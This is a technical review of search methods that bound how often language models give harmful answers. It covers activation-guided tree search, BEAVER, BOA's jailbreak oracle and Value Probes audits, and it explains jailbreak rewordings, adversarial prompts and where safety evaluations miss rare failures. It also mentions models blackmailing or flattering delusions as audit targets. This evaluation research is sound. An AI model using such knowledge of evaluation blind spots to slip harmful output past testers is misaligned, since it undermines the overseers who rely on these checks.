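Sampling found no failures in 64 of the 70 settings. In most of those, the search still gave positive bounds, from about 10⁻³⁹ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The highest came from Experiment IV at a temperature of 0.4.

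The sampling baseline was so small that its result of zero is unsurprising. Nazeri and colleagues report its size in tokens, but their intervals imply the number of complete responses. If N clean responses give an upper limit of U, then N = ln(0.025) / ln(1 − U). An upper limit of 0.264 means about 12 responses, and 0.038, the lowest in any experiment, means about 95. Those 95 responses averaged about ten tokens each, the length of a short refusal.

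The usefulness of a positive bound depends on its size. In Experiment II, at a temperature of 0.8, the bound is 5.95 × 10⁻⁷. If users sent that prompt a billion times under those settings, the model would produce at least about 600 failures on average. A bound of 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ has no practical meaning. It shows only that p is not zero, which is true of almost any model sampled without truncation, since every token then has some probability.

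Such tiny probabilities are common at low temperatures. A temperature of 0.2 raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the fifth power. A token that is a hundredth as likely as the top choice at temperature 1 is therefore only 10⁻¹⁰ times as likely at 0.2, and a path that contains four such tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰.

Lower bounds are also a poor way to rank models by safety. Experiments II and V used the same prompt on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. At temperature 1.0 and K = 10, the larger model's bound is about 30 billion times lower, but at K = 20 the two bounds are within a factor of two. The wider truncation may let in harmful branches that K = 10 excludes, or the search at K = 10 may have missed branches that were there. The bounds alone don't show which explanation is right.

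The search also found a branch like C in the toy tree. Nazeri and colleagues describe a strange opening token that has a low probability but is still among the ten most likely, and after which the model gives a harmful answer. Sampling would almost never reach this branch. They suggest a second use for the method, in which developers could use such responses in further training.

The judge looks for forbidden terms, so all of these numbers can include responses that would not help anyone. For example, some of the failing responses that the paper prints list the explosive itself, under another name, as one of its own ingredients. A list of everyday words is an even cruder test, because it would count a sentence about the fire brigade as a failure.

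### Where sampling gave a far higher limit

Sampling did find failures in the six remaining settings, all on Llama-3.1-8B at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0. These six results are in the paper's appendix. The main text covers only Experiments I and II, where sampling always returned zero.

In Experiment VI, at temperature 1.0 and K = 10, sampling estimated p at 0.086, which fits four failures in about 46 responses. The lower limit of that estimate was 0.024. The search gave a lower bound of 4.18 × 10⁻⁹, almost six million times smaller than sampling's lower limit. In Experiment VII, at temperature 1.0 and K = 20, one sampled response in ten failed, and sampling's lower limit was 0.027. The search gave a lower bound of 5.68 × 10⁻¹⁶, nearly 50 trillion times smaller.

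The search results are still correct, because 4.18 × 10⁻⁹ is a lower bound on p and 0.086 is above it. But if p is close to 0.086, the search found only about one part in 20 million of the failing mass. An evaluator who read the bound as an estimate would conclude that the prompt was practically safe, even though it fails almost one time in ten.

The failing responses printed in the paper suggest why. Many begin with a sentence or two of warnings, which the model can word in many different ways, before they reach a forbidden term. If the term comes at the fortieth token and each token before it has a probability of 0.5, the path's probability is about 10⁻¹². It would take roughly a hundred billion such paths to add up to a p of 0.086, and a search must find them one at a time.

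Running both methods takes little compute and gives a better interval than either alone. The sound lower bound can never be wrong, so whenever it is higher than sampling's lower limit, an evaluator can use it instead, and the interval still holds with 95% confidence. For Experiment II at temperature 1.0 and K = 10, the combined interval runs from 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.052, so its ends still differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

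### Whether the activations help

Nazeri and colleagues compare their search with sampling but not with the same search under a simpler guide. Their results show that a search can find failures that a few dozen samples miss, but not how much the harmful direction contributes. A natural control would rank leaves by path probability alone. Wadhwa and colleagues later used this approach to certify more prompts as risky for the same budget. Another control would skip the search. The 64 harmful responses used to compute v are also paths in the generation tree, so the evaluator could run the target model over each one to get its path probability, then sum the probabilities of those that fail.

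Nazeri and colleagues name two limitations. The search still has to expand part of a tree that grows quickly, and the guide depends on harm corresponding to an approximately straight direction in the activations. They expect that larger models may represent harm in more complicated ways, which would make the bounds less useful but still sound. The largest model they tested, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters, and all but two of the bounds for it are below 10⁻¹⁶.

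*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) gives better evidence that activations can guide a search, though on a related problem. It searches for conversations in which a model misbehaves, for example by flattering a user's delusions or resorting to blackmail. Each step in the search tree is a whole exchange between a simulated user and the model. Jao and Lampinen train a linear function of the model's activations to predict the judge's scores on the current exchange and later ones, with each later exchange counting for 10% less than the one before. At every step, their program keeps only the four conversations with the highest predictions, which is a form of *beam search*.

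On 18 kinds of misbehaviour and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, this method raised an audit's highest score by roughly 50% over a standard audit that used the same number of tokens. Jao and Lampinen also ran the control that Nazeri and colleagues lack, in which the program keeps four conversations at random. This control beat the standard audit on average at every model size, so part of the gain comes from searching several branches at once. They report that using the activations to choose which conversations to keep adds a substantial further improvement.

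Their predictor is closer to h(y) than a cosine similarity is, because its training target includes what happens later in the conversation. Well-behaved models rarely produce the failures needed for training, so it also helps that the training conversations can come from a smaller or older model, as long as the target model's activations are recorded on them. But the program looks for the worst conversation it can find and does not add up the path probabilities of the failures, so it produces a list of failures rather than a bound on p.

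## Searching the most probable responses first

A search that only adds up the probabilities of failing branches gives a lower bound on p but no upper bound. BEAVER, the program by Wadhwa and colleagues, gives both by also adding up the probabilities of branches that have turned out harmless. The remaining probability is the most by which the lower bound can fall short of p. BEAVER doesn't use activations, and at every step it expands the branch with the highest path probability, whether or not that branch looks harmful.

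The first version, from December 2025, worked only with irreversible failures. The November 2026 version accepts any deterministic judge and uses irreversibility only to save work.

### The trie and its frontier

BEAVER stores the explored part of the generation tree in a *token trie*, a tree in which responses with the same opening share a path, so the program runs the forward pass at each opening only once. The leaves of the trie form the *frontier*, and each leaf is passing, failing or unresolved. Unresolved leaves include unfinished responses and finished ones that the judge has not yet evaluated.

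The program repeats one step. It takes the unresolved leaf with the highest path probability and does one of two things:

- If the response is unfinished, the program *expands* the leaf. It runs one forward pass and adds a child for each possible next token. All the children start as unresolved.
- If the response is finished, the program *classifies* the leaf by asking the judge. This takes no forward pass.

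The search stops when no unresolved leaf has a path probability above a chosen *tolerance* ε, or when it has used up its budget of forward passes.

### Bounds on both sides

Let F be the total path probability of the failing leaves, H that of the passing (harmless) leaves and U the unresolved mass. The three add up to 1, and

F ≤ p ≤ F + U.

Wadhwa and colleagues state the equivalent limits on 1 − p, which are H and H + U.

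The proof uses the fact that each expansion adds a child for every token. Every complete response is therefore either a leaf or below exactly one unfinished leaf. The responses counted in F all fail, so p is at least F, while those counted in H all pass and add nothing to p. The complete responses below an unfinished leaf have a total probability equal to that leaf's path probability, so failures below all the unfinished leaves together contribute between 0 and U to p.

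The interval never widens. Expanding a leaf replaces it with children whose probabilities sum to its own, so neither limit changes. Classification moves probability out of U, which either raises the lower limit or lowers the upper one.

On the toy tree, BEAVER expands the root, then A, B and C. In the table, the judge classifies each finished response as soon as it appears.

| Node expanded | Lower bound on p | Upper bound on p | Unresolved mass |
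|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01001 | 0.01 |
| B | 1.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.198 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0001 |
| C | 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |

Each pass at A and B lowers the upper bound roughly a hundredfold, because those branches hold nearly all the probability. The lower bound stays at a fifth of p or less until the last pass, because most of the failures lie below C.

When later tokens can't undo a failure, the judge can also check unfinished responses. In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a small model answers a request to list files by writing shell commands. The judge fails any response that deletes files, changes permissions or touches the password file. With a tolerance of 0.08 and a judge that checks only finished responses, BEAVER needs eight forward passes and puts p between 0.09 and 0.42. If the judge also checks each token as it appears, it immediately fails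 the commands that delete files or change permissions. These have a combined probability of 0.17, which becomes the new lower bound, and BEAVER needs only five passes.

Poole (2013), in *The use of conflicts in searching Bayesian networks*, which dates from 1993, used a bound of this kind to diagnose faulty circuits. The search assigned values to the circuit's variables one at a time, most probable first, and the total probability of the assignments still in the queue limited the error in the answer. Poole warned that the method is efficient only when nearly every variable has one value with a probability close to 1. In the example circuit, each gate works with a probability of 0.99999. A language model often gives one token a probability close to 1 in the middle of a word or a fixed phrase, but its top token is much less probable at the start of a sentence.

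Another early method, in *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (2013), expanded the hypothesis with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds. In a generation tree, the total probability of the failing responses below an unresolved leaf is between zero and the leaf's path probability. The most probable leaf therefore has the widest gap, so this rule picks the same leaf as searching the most probable responses first.

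### Keeping the pruned mass in the bound

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a single expansion would add 150,000 children. BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens, and among those only the ones within a top-p of 0.99. It also limits the size of the frontier by discarding the least probable leaves. The program adds all the discarded probability to a running total M. The upper bound becomes F + U + M, which counts every discarded response as a failure, and the lower bound doesn't change. The remaining tokens keep their original probabilities, so the bounds apply to the untruncated model.

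Leaving M out would change what the result means. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) restrict the model to its top-k tokens at each step, cut that set further by cumulative probability, and verify the restricted model. Their guarantee doesn't cover responses that only the full model can produce. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, however, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) explore the tree level by level, send the probability of every discarded branch to a separate state, and include that state's probability in the upper limit.

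Pruning keeps the upper bound from falling below M. In BEAVER's main experiments, M averaged 0.0015 on one task and about 0.02 on the other two. Those averages are low considering that the top-p filter alone can remove 1% of the probability at every step, which would come to 27% over 32 tokens.

### Why the most probable leaf comes first

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most probable leaf first reaches any given tolerance in the fewest possible forward passes. The theorem compares this strategy with every method that starts at the root, expands one unfinished leaf per pass, and classifies finished responses without a pass.

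Let E(ε) be the set of unfinished responses with a path probability above ε. Any method must expand all of them to reach the tolerance. Suppose a method has not expanded one member, y. The first unexpanded node on the path from the root to y is then an unfinished leaf. This leaf is at least as probable as y, because path probability never increases down the tree. Its path probability is therefore above ε, so the method has not reached the tolerance.

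BEAVER always expands the most probable unresolved leaf and stops when none has a probability above ε. It therefore expands only nodes in E(ε), and the number of expansions is exactly the size of that set.

With a length cap of L, the search takes fewer than L/ε passes. Partial responses of the same length exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. For L = 32 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 32,000 passes. On Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the search averaged 1,160 passes for prompts about code and 561 for prompts that invite toxic language.

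The theorem does not imply that BEAVER is optimal at finding failures, because the proof does not use the judge, and the set E(ε) is the same whatever counts as a failure. On the toy tree, a two-pass search that follows the theorem expands the root and A, which gives a lower bound of 9.9 × 10⁻⁶. Expanding the root and C instead would give a lower bound eight times as high.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee the narrowest interval. The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved leaf separately, but the width of the interval is the sum of those probabilities. A thousand unresolved leaves with a probability of 0.0002 each would all meet a tolerance of 0.001, but the interval would still be 0.2 wide. Expanding the most probable leaf first also doesn't always narrow the interval fastest. If one leaf has a probability of 0.5 and branches widely, while another has a probability of 0.4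 and is about to end, expanding the second resolves more probability immediately. However, identifying which leaf is about to end requires running the model on both.

### Tests on short answers

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on three tasks and five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each task, they drew 300 prompts, each combining a request with instructions that press the model to comply.

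- In the privacy task, the model sees five names with their email addresses, then a sixth name. It fails if it outputs any of 3,294 real addresses from a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron.
- In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ file from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. The judge applies 64 pattern rules to the code.
- In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence chosen because it tends to provoke toxic text, and a trained classifier is the judge.

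Answers could be up to 16 tokens long in the privacy task and 32 in the others, and the model sampled at temperature 1. The budget was 500 forward passes per prompt for privacy and 2,500 for the other two. BEAVER certified a prompt as *risky* if the lower bound on p was above 0.1 and as *safe* if the upper bound was below 0.1, and left the rest *open*. These labels concern whether the model fails more than one time in ten, which is very different from whether p is one in a million.

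The baseline verifier draws ordinary samples and adds the path probability of each new response to the passing or failing total. Its bounds are also sound, but drawing the same response again does not tighten them, and the verifier reruns the forward passes for a shared opening every time.

On the privacy task, the two methods' counts of risky prompts differed by at most one. Each model was risky on 145 to 162 of the 300 prompts. BEAVER needed 15 to 26 passes per prompt, and the baseline needed about 13 times as many on average. Most of the probability in this task lies on a few addresses, which the baseline drew repeatedly.

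The verdicts differed most on toxicity, where the headline result is that BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as the baseline did. The ratio was even higher on some models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, BEAVER certified 93 prompts as risky using about 175,000 passes in total, while the baseline certified 4 using about 740,000. On the code task with the same model, BEAVER certified 97 prompts as risky and the baseline 95, but BEAVER certified 57 as safe and the baseline 29.

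Much of the gain on toxicity probably comes from judging responses before they are complete. BEAVER runs the classifier after every token, and when an opening is toxic, it counts every response that starts with that opening as toxic. The baseline adds only the probability of the one response it drew, which is usually tiny after 32 tokens of free text. On the first 50 toxicity prompts with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the mean lower bound on p was 0.70 for BEAVER and 0.04 for the baseline.

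The baseline is also much weaker than plain Monte Carlo at determining whether a prompt is risky. About 2,500 passes are enough to generate 78 responses of 32 tokens. If 20 of them fail, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.16 to 0.37, which is enough to call the prompt risky. An evaluator who accepts 95% confidence can often get the same result as BEAVER from a few dozen samples.

BEAVER's bounds are certain only for the probabilities that the program receives. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with the same settings, three to six of the 300 verdicts changed, because the software that served the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. Counting forward passes also leaves out the time spent running the classifier, which was 73% of the total on toxicity.

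### Other ways to choose the next leaf

The order of expansion affects only how quickly the bounds tighten. Wadhwa and colleagues compared their rule with two alternatives on the code and toxicity prompts, using Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. The first alternative picks the next leaf at random, in proportion to path probability. The second, called UCB, scores each leaf by multiplying its path probability by an optimistic estimate of the failure rate below it, based on finished responses already found in the same part of the tree. This score has the same form as the ideal guide, P(y | x) × h(y).

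Compared with the most-probable-first rule, the random rule took 1.4 times as many passes on code and 2.2 to 2.4 times as many on toxicity. UCB took about 1.3 times as many on code and 1.3 to 1.7 times as many on toxicity. The theorem predicts that both would need more passes, since all three rules had to reach the same tolerance. The number of risky prompts changed by at most two, but the extra passes did classify some prompts that had been left undecided. On code with Qwen3-4B, UCB certified 73 prompts as safe, compared with 54 for the most-probable-first rule.

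Of the three rules, only UCB directs its search toward failures, and at a threshold of 10% this hardly helped. A prompt that fails this often usually has failures on its probable branches, where any of the rules will find them. The experiment doesn't test whether an estimate of the failure rate would help when the failures lie below an opening like C.

The same limit applies to the comparison with the search guided by activations. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method and ran it on the first 50 prompts of the code and toxicity tasks. They used the same judge and, for each prompt, set the budget to the number of passes BEAVER had used.

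| Task and model | Risky: BEAVER | Risky: activation guide | Mean lower bound on p: BEAVER | Mean lower bound on p: activation guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 19 | 12 | 0.306 | 0.163 |
| Code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 13 | 0.293 | 0.192 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 | 6 | 0.083 | 0.066 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 20 | 0.701 | 0.342 |

BEAVER certified more prompts as risky than the guided search did in all four settings. The guided search also overran its budget because of the passes it uses for scoring, taking 1.1 to 1.8 times as many passes as BEAVER. The guided search gives only a lower bound on the failure probability, so it can't certify any prompt as safe.

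Several differences besides the guide may explain the result. The guided search keeps only ten tokens at each expansion, compared with up to 500 for BEAVER, and it spends half its budget on completing openings greedily. The test also suits BEAVER better, because Nazeri and colleagues built the guided search for much rarer failures. Finding such failures doesn't count in a test of whether p exceeds 0.1, so the result doesn't show which search would find them sooner.

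### Certificates over a population of prompts

Each BEAVER verdict applies to one prompt. To generalize to many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues defined a population of 4,096 to 10,000 prompts for each task, each combining a request with surrounding instructions. The 300 test prompts are a random sample from this population, so the share that BEAVER certifies as risky can be given a Clopper-Pearson interval. The table gives the number of risky prompts out of 300, with the 95% interval for the share in brackets.

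| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 (0.452–0.568) | 103 (0.290–0.400) | 54 (0.138–0.228) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 (0.426–0.541) | 117 (0.334–0.448) | 281 (0.903–0.961) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 (0.482–0.597) | 120 (0.344–0.458) | 262 (0.830–0.909) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 (0.465–0.581) | 97 (0.271–0.379) | 93 (0.258–0.366) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 (0.445–0.561) | 155 (0.459–0.574) | 279 (0.895–0.956) |

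The result for each sampled prompt is certain, and the guarantee extends from the sample to the population with 95% confidence. The populations consist of prompts designed to provoke failures, so the shares do not describe ordinary use.

Wadhwa and colleagues note that the upper ends of the intervals limit only the share of prompts that BEAVER would certify as risky. An open prompt may also fail more than one time in ten. On code, Qwen3-4B had 103 risky prompts, 54 safe ones and 143 open ones, so as many as 246 of the 300 could be above that threshold. Counting the open prompts raises the upper limit on the share from 0.40 to about 0.86.

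Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and this chain is too long to search, so it has to be sampled. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and ran BEAVER on the answer that follows each chain. With a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, seven of the ten toxicity prompts and nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others.

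### How far the bounds reach when failures are rare

To certify that p is below 10⁻⁶, BEAVER would have to reduce F + U + M below 10⁻⁶, which means resolving all but a millionth of the probability and pruning almost nothing. A long run on Qwen3-4B, with 300 prompts per task and enough budget for every prompt to reach tolerance, fell far short of this. The gap is the difference between the two bounds.

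| Task | Tolerance | Mean gap | Mean forward passes | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10⁻² | 0.393 | 219 | 176 |
| Code | 10⁻³ | 0.247 | 1,161 | 143 |
| Code | 10⁻⁴ | 0.153 | 6,126 | 99 |
| Toxicity | 10⁻² | 0.268 | 82 | 118 |
| Toxicity | 10⁻³ | 0.224 | 561 | 103 |
| Toxicity | 10⁻⁴ | 0.178 | 4,068 | 95 |

Each tenfold cut in tolerance requires five to seven times as many passes. It reduces the mean gap by a little under 40% on code and by about 20% on toxicity. If the rate for code continued, the mean gap would reach a millionth after about 25 more cuts, each requiring at least five times as many passes as the one before. This extrapolation is crude, but the number of passes required would be far beyond any compute budget.

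A harmless opening stays unresolved until the response ends, so irreversibility does not help confirm that a response is safe. Refusals are especially hard to confirm because the model can word them in many ways. In the toxicity test with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 301 of the sampled chains ended with a decision to refuse. BEAVER could certify only one of the 301 answers as safe, even at the 10% threshold, because each wording was too improbable for the search to follow, but together the wordings held too much of the probability to ignore.

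A far simpler model has the same problem. Spieker and colleagues studied a small network with a 53-token vocabulary that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. Its best-trained version gets every test case right under greedy decoding, yet their search leaves 2.6% of the probability unresolved on average. On a subset of 200 parts, much lower pruning thresholds reduced the figure only to 1.9%. None of the plans they kept put the steps in the wrong order, but they point out that some of the discarded plans might. The probability of a wrongly ordered plan could therefore be as high as the total discarded probability, around one in fifty.

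The decoding settings matter more than extra compute. Wadhwa and colleagues also ran BEAVER on Qwen3-4B's sampling distributions under narrower decoding settings, rescaling the probabilities after truncation.

| Setting | Mean gap, code | Mean gap, toxicity | Passes, code | Passes, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.248 | 0.224 | 1,134 | 558 |
| Temperature 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.151 | 894 | 539 |
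| Temperature 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.070 | 531 | 404 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 0.011 | 0.036 | 305 | 304 |
| Greedy | 0.000 | 0.000 | 27 | 17 |

The settings in the fourth row resemble those that developers recommend for real use. With these settings, BEAVER closes most of the gap with a quarter to a half of the passes, and it leaves 9 of the 300 code prompts open, compared with 144 at temperature 1. But a gap of 0.011 is 11,000 times too wide to certify a p of one in a million.

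The lower bound is more useful when failures are rare, provided that they are concentrated. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, BEAVER expanded every unfinished response with a path probability above one in 10,000, using about 6,100 passes per code prompt. Plain sampling needs an average of 10,000 responses to enter a particular branch with a probability of 10⁻⁴, or 320,000 passes at 32 tokens per response. So if a single opening with a probability just above 10⁻⁴ leads straight to a harmful answer, BEAVER finds it with about one-fiftieth as many passes. But if the same total probability of failure is spread over a million responses that branch apart early, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, BEAVER stops long before it reaches any of them.

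## Asking whether any single harmful response is likely enough

BEAVER needs many forward passes because it bounds the total probability of failure. An easier question is whether the model has even one harmful response that is reasonably likely. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) call this the *jailbreak oracle problem* in *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, and wrote a program named BOA to solve it. They posted the paper in June 2025 and presented a revised version, *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, at the MLSys 2026 conference.

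BOA looks for a response y of n tokens that meets two conditions:

J(y) = 1 and P(y | x) ≥ τ(n).

The result is yes if there is at least one response that the judge marks as a failure and whose path probability reaches a threshold τ(n) that depends on the response's length. Otherwise, the result is no.

### A threshold that falls with length

A fixed threshold would not work, because path probability shrinks as a response gets longer, whether or not the response is harmful. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how fast it shrinks with a *branching factor*, the number of equally likely tokens that would be as unpredictable as the model's average step. For Llama-3.1-8B on science and mathematics questions, the branching factor was 1.31 at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, which are also BOA's default settings for that model. At this rate, the probability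 of a typical answer falls below 10⁻⁴ by its 35th token and reaches about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁴ at 200 tokens.

Lin and colleagues therefore compare a harmful response with ordinary responses of the same length. Let Lₙ be the average probability of the first n tokens of a response, taken over responses that the model itself generates. The threshold is

τ(n) = ε × Lₙ,

where the evaluator chooses ε. In the main experiments it is 10⁻⁴. BEAVER's tolerance has the same symbol but is a fixed probability, whereas this ε is a ratio. Lin and colleagues estimate Lₙ from answers to harmless prompts, so the baseline does not come from the prompt under test.

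For a single prompt, Lₙ is the sum of the squared probabilities of all n-token openings, because the model generates each opening with its own probability. If each first token in the toy tree has one failing and one harmless successor, L₂ is about 0.98 and the threshold at ε = 10⁻⁴ is 9.8 × 10⁻⁵. The most likely failing response begins with C and has a probability of only 8.0 × 10⁻⁵, so the correct answer is no, even though p is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. At ε = 10⁻⁵ the answer is yes.

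### A witness, an exhausted search or a timeout

BOA begins by sampling responses, which is enough for prompts that fail often. If no sampled response qualifies, it starts a priority search, in which a language model rates partial responses and BOA extends the highest-rated ones first. BOA drops any branch whose path probability falls below the threshold, but the order of the search depends only on the ratings.

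A search ends when it finds a *witness* (a harmful response that meets the threshold), runs out of branches to explore, or runs out of time. The June 2025 version reports results for 90 prompts, with a limit of 25 minutes per prompt. The table gives the number of prompts with each outcome.

| Model | Witness found | Search exhausted | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | 81 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 5 | 84 | 1 |
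| Llama 3 (8B) | 15 | 74 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 47 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 28 | 17 | 45 |

If the search finds a qualifying response, called a witness, that proves one exists for the stated model, decoding settings and judge. In that version, Lin and colleagues also treat a search that finishes without finding one as proof that none exists. For Llama 2, they add the prompts whose searches timed out to those with witnesses and conclude that at most six of the 90 prompts could have a qualifying response.

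That conclusion is too strong, because the program skips branches that a filter rules out as unpromising, and some of those could contain harmful answers. The printed algorithm also applies the threshold to every partial answer at its current length. A fixed threshold would not exclude any response that ends above it, because a response's probability never increases as tokens are added. But τ(n) falls as the length n grows, so a response can be below the threshold early on and above it by the end if its later tokens are unusually predictable. The program drops such a response the first time it falls below the threshold, so it can miss failures that follow a very improbable opening.

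*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proved that, for an older kind of language model with no cap on response length, no algorithm can always decide whether any text has more than a given probability. With a length cap, a program could in principle decide this by checking every response.

### Results on 128 prompts

For the MLSys version, Lin and colleagues tested eight models on 128 prompts, with ten minutes per prompt. They also compared BOA with plain sampling and with beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial responses at each step. All three methods generated the same number of tokens.

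On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found a harmful response for 31 prompts (24.2%), compared with 15 (11.7%) for sampling and 18 (14.1%) for beam search. It found failures that neither random draws nor the most probable paths reached with the same number of tokens. On Vicuna, BOA reached 95.3% and sampling 91.4%, a difference of five prompts that could be chance. Sampling finds failures easily on a model that gives harmful answers to most requests, so searching adds little.

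Lin and colleagues report timeouts on 41% to 70% of the prompts. This range cannot include Vicuna, where BOA found a harmful response for all but six prompts. A timeout gives no upper limit on p, however many sequences the search has checked. With all its optimizations, BOA judged an average of 9,726 sequences per prompt in its priority search. If that many random samples were all harmless, they would give an upper limit on p, but a guided search does not sample at random.

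There is direct evidence that searches miss harmful responses when they time out. In the June 2025 tests, Lin and colleagues first searched Llama 3.1 under narrower decoding settings, where the tree is smaller. Within 100 seconds per prompt, this found twice as many harmful responses as the ordinary search for top-k sampling with k = 10 and k = 20. All of these responses were also possible under the wider settings, so the ordinary search had not reached the extra ones before time ran out.

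Decoding settings also had a large effect. On Llama 3 8B, some rates rose from below 30% with top-p to nearly 100% with top-k. Top-p removes improbable alternatives to a refusal, while top-k keeps them.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. In a development test on Llama 2, BOA found a harmful response for 52.6% to 70.0% of the prompts, depending on which language model was the judge. Lin and colleagues chose the judge with the highest rate, a 3-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family had the lowest. The judge appears both to guide the search and to decide whether the responses it finds are harmful, so a high rate could reflect a better search or a more lenient judge.

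Lin and colleagues also use BOA to re-examine published attack results. For one set of adversarial prompts on Qwen 3, greedy decoding gave harmful answers to 13.3% of the prompts, while BOA found harmful answers for 46.9%. They conclude that greedy evaluation severely underestimates vulnerability. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that succeeding in one attempt and succeeding at least once in many attempts are different quantities. They liken some published comparisons to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. BOA's rate also rises with the time limit, so it is comparable only between searches with the same limit.

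### One likely response or many unlikely ones

Suppose a million different harmful responses each have a probability of 10⁻⁹. Then p is 10⁻³, so the model gives a harmful answer about once in a thousand tries. If the threshold for responses of their length is 10⁻⁸, none of them reaches it, and even a perfect search would find no harmful response that is likely enough.

The answer is yes if a single harmful response has a probability just above the threshold, even if every other response is harmless. p is then just the probability of that one response. Finding a harmful response above the threshold therefore gives a lower bound on p, as a single failing branch does in the search by Nazeri and colleagues. A no answer doesn't give a useful upper bound, because a huge number of harmful responses could have probabilities just below the threshold.

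Language models do spread probability in this way. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that different wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", share its probability, so each wording is less likely than the answer as a whole. A harmful answer of several paragraphs can be worded in far more ways.

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) show how much a yes-or-no test can miss. Under greedy decoding, all four models they tested refused all 100 harmful requests. They then followed at most two tokens at each step for eight steps, had a language model judge the resulting openings, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The total was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

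They also tried 18 rewordings of each request designed to defeat refusals. On three of the models, at least one rewording produced a harmful answer for every request tested, so those models scored the same on this measure. The highest total over the rewordings still differed, at 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for both Qwen models.

Eight tokens cover only the start of an answer, so these totals are rough. They still correlated moderately with the share of harmful answers among 100 full-length samples (rank coefficients of 0.53 to 0.73 across the four models).

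Engineers who test autonomous systems call searching for individual failures *falsification* and measuring how often failures occur *failure probability estimation*. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely one, without exploring the rest. Lin and colleagues describe BOA as a falsification tool and say that an unsuccessful search does not prove safety.

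### Why ε = 10⁻⁴ is not one failure in 10,000

ε measures how likely a response is relative to an average response of the same length. Any particular long response is extremely improbable, so one that BOA finds at ε = 10⁻⁴ can be far rarer than the once in every 10,000 generations that Lin and colleagues say is possible.

For example, suppose every step offers two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The branching factor is then 1.38, close to the value for Llama-3.1-8B. Two independent answers choose the same token at any given step with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so L₂₀₀ is 0.82²⁰⁰, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁸. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the threshold is 5.8 × 10⁻²², so a response exactly at the threshold would appear about once in 2 × 10²¹ answers.

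The chance of getting *some* harmful answer may be much higher than the chance of getting any single one. Suppose the model enters a harmful branch with probability q, then writes text as varied as its ordinary answers. Harmful answers in that branch then have an average probability of about q × Lₙ. A response with exactly this probability meets the threshold when q is at least ε, so in this special case ε does correspond to a rate.

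But a witness can be more likely than average. The most likely wording in the branch uses the 0.9 token every time, so once the model is in the branch, a 200-token response with that wording has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. That wording meets the threshold even if the model enters the branch only once in a trillion answers. Under the definition, the answer can therefore be yes at ε = 10⁻⁴ even when p is 10⁻¹², although BOA's printed algorithm would drop such a branch at the start.

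The experiments also make it hard to read ε as a rate. On Llama 3.1, BOA found qualifying responses for 41.1% of the prompts at ε = 1, compared with 52.2% at ε = 10⁻⁴. If ε were a rate, the model would give a harmful answer to those prompts every time at ε = 1, which is implausible for a model trained to refuse.

An absolute threshold would avoid this confusion but reveal little about long answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove that no harmful response to a set of prompts has a probability above 10⁻⁶. At Llama-3.1-8B's branching factor, the probability of a typical answer falls below 10⁻⁶ by its 52nd token. A model could give long harmful answers to every one of those prompts and still pass, as long as it varied the wording.

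## Adding up near-copies of a known text with beam search

When the probability of a failure is spread across many similar responses, an evaluator can add up the probabilities of those responses. Cooper and colleagues do this for an exactly defined failure, in which the model reproduces a passage of its training data, either word for word or with a few changes. Such copying can expose private information or reproduce copyrighted work. The evaluator prompts the model with the start of a passage and compares its response with the *target*, which consists of the next tokens in the passage, usually 50 of them.

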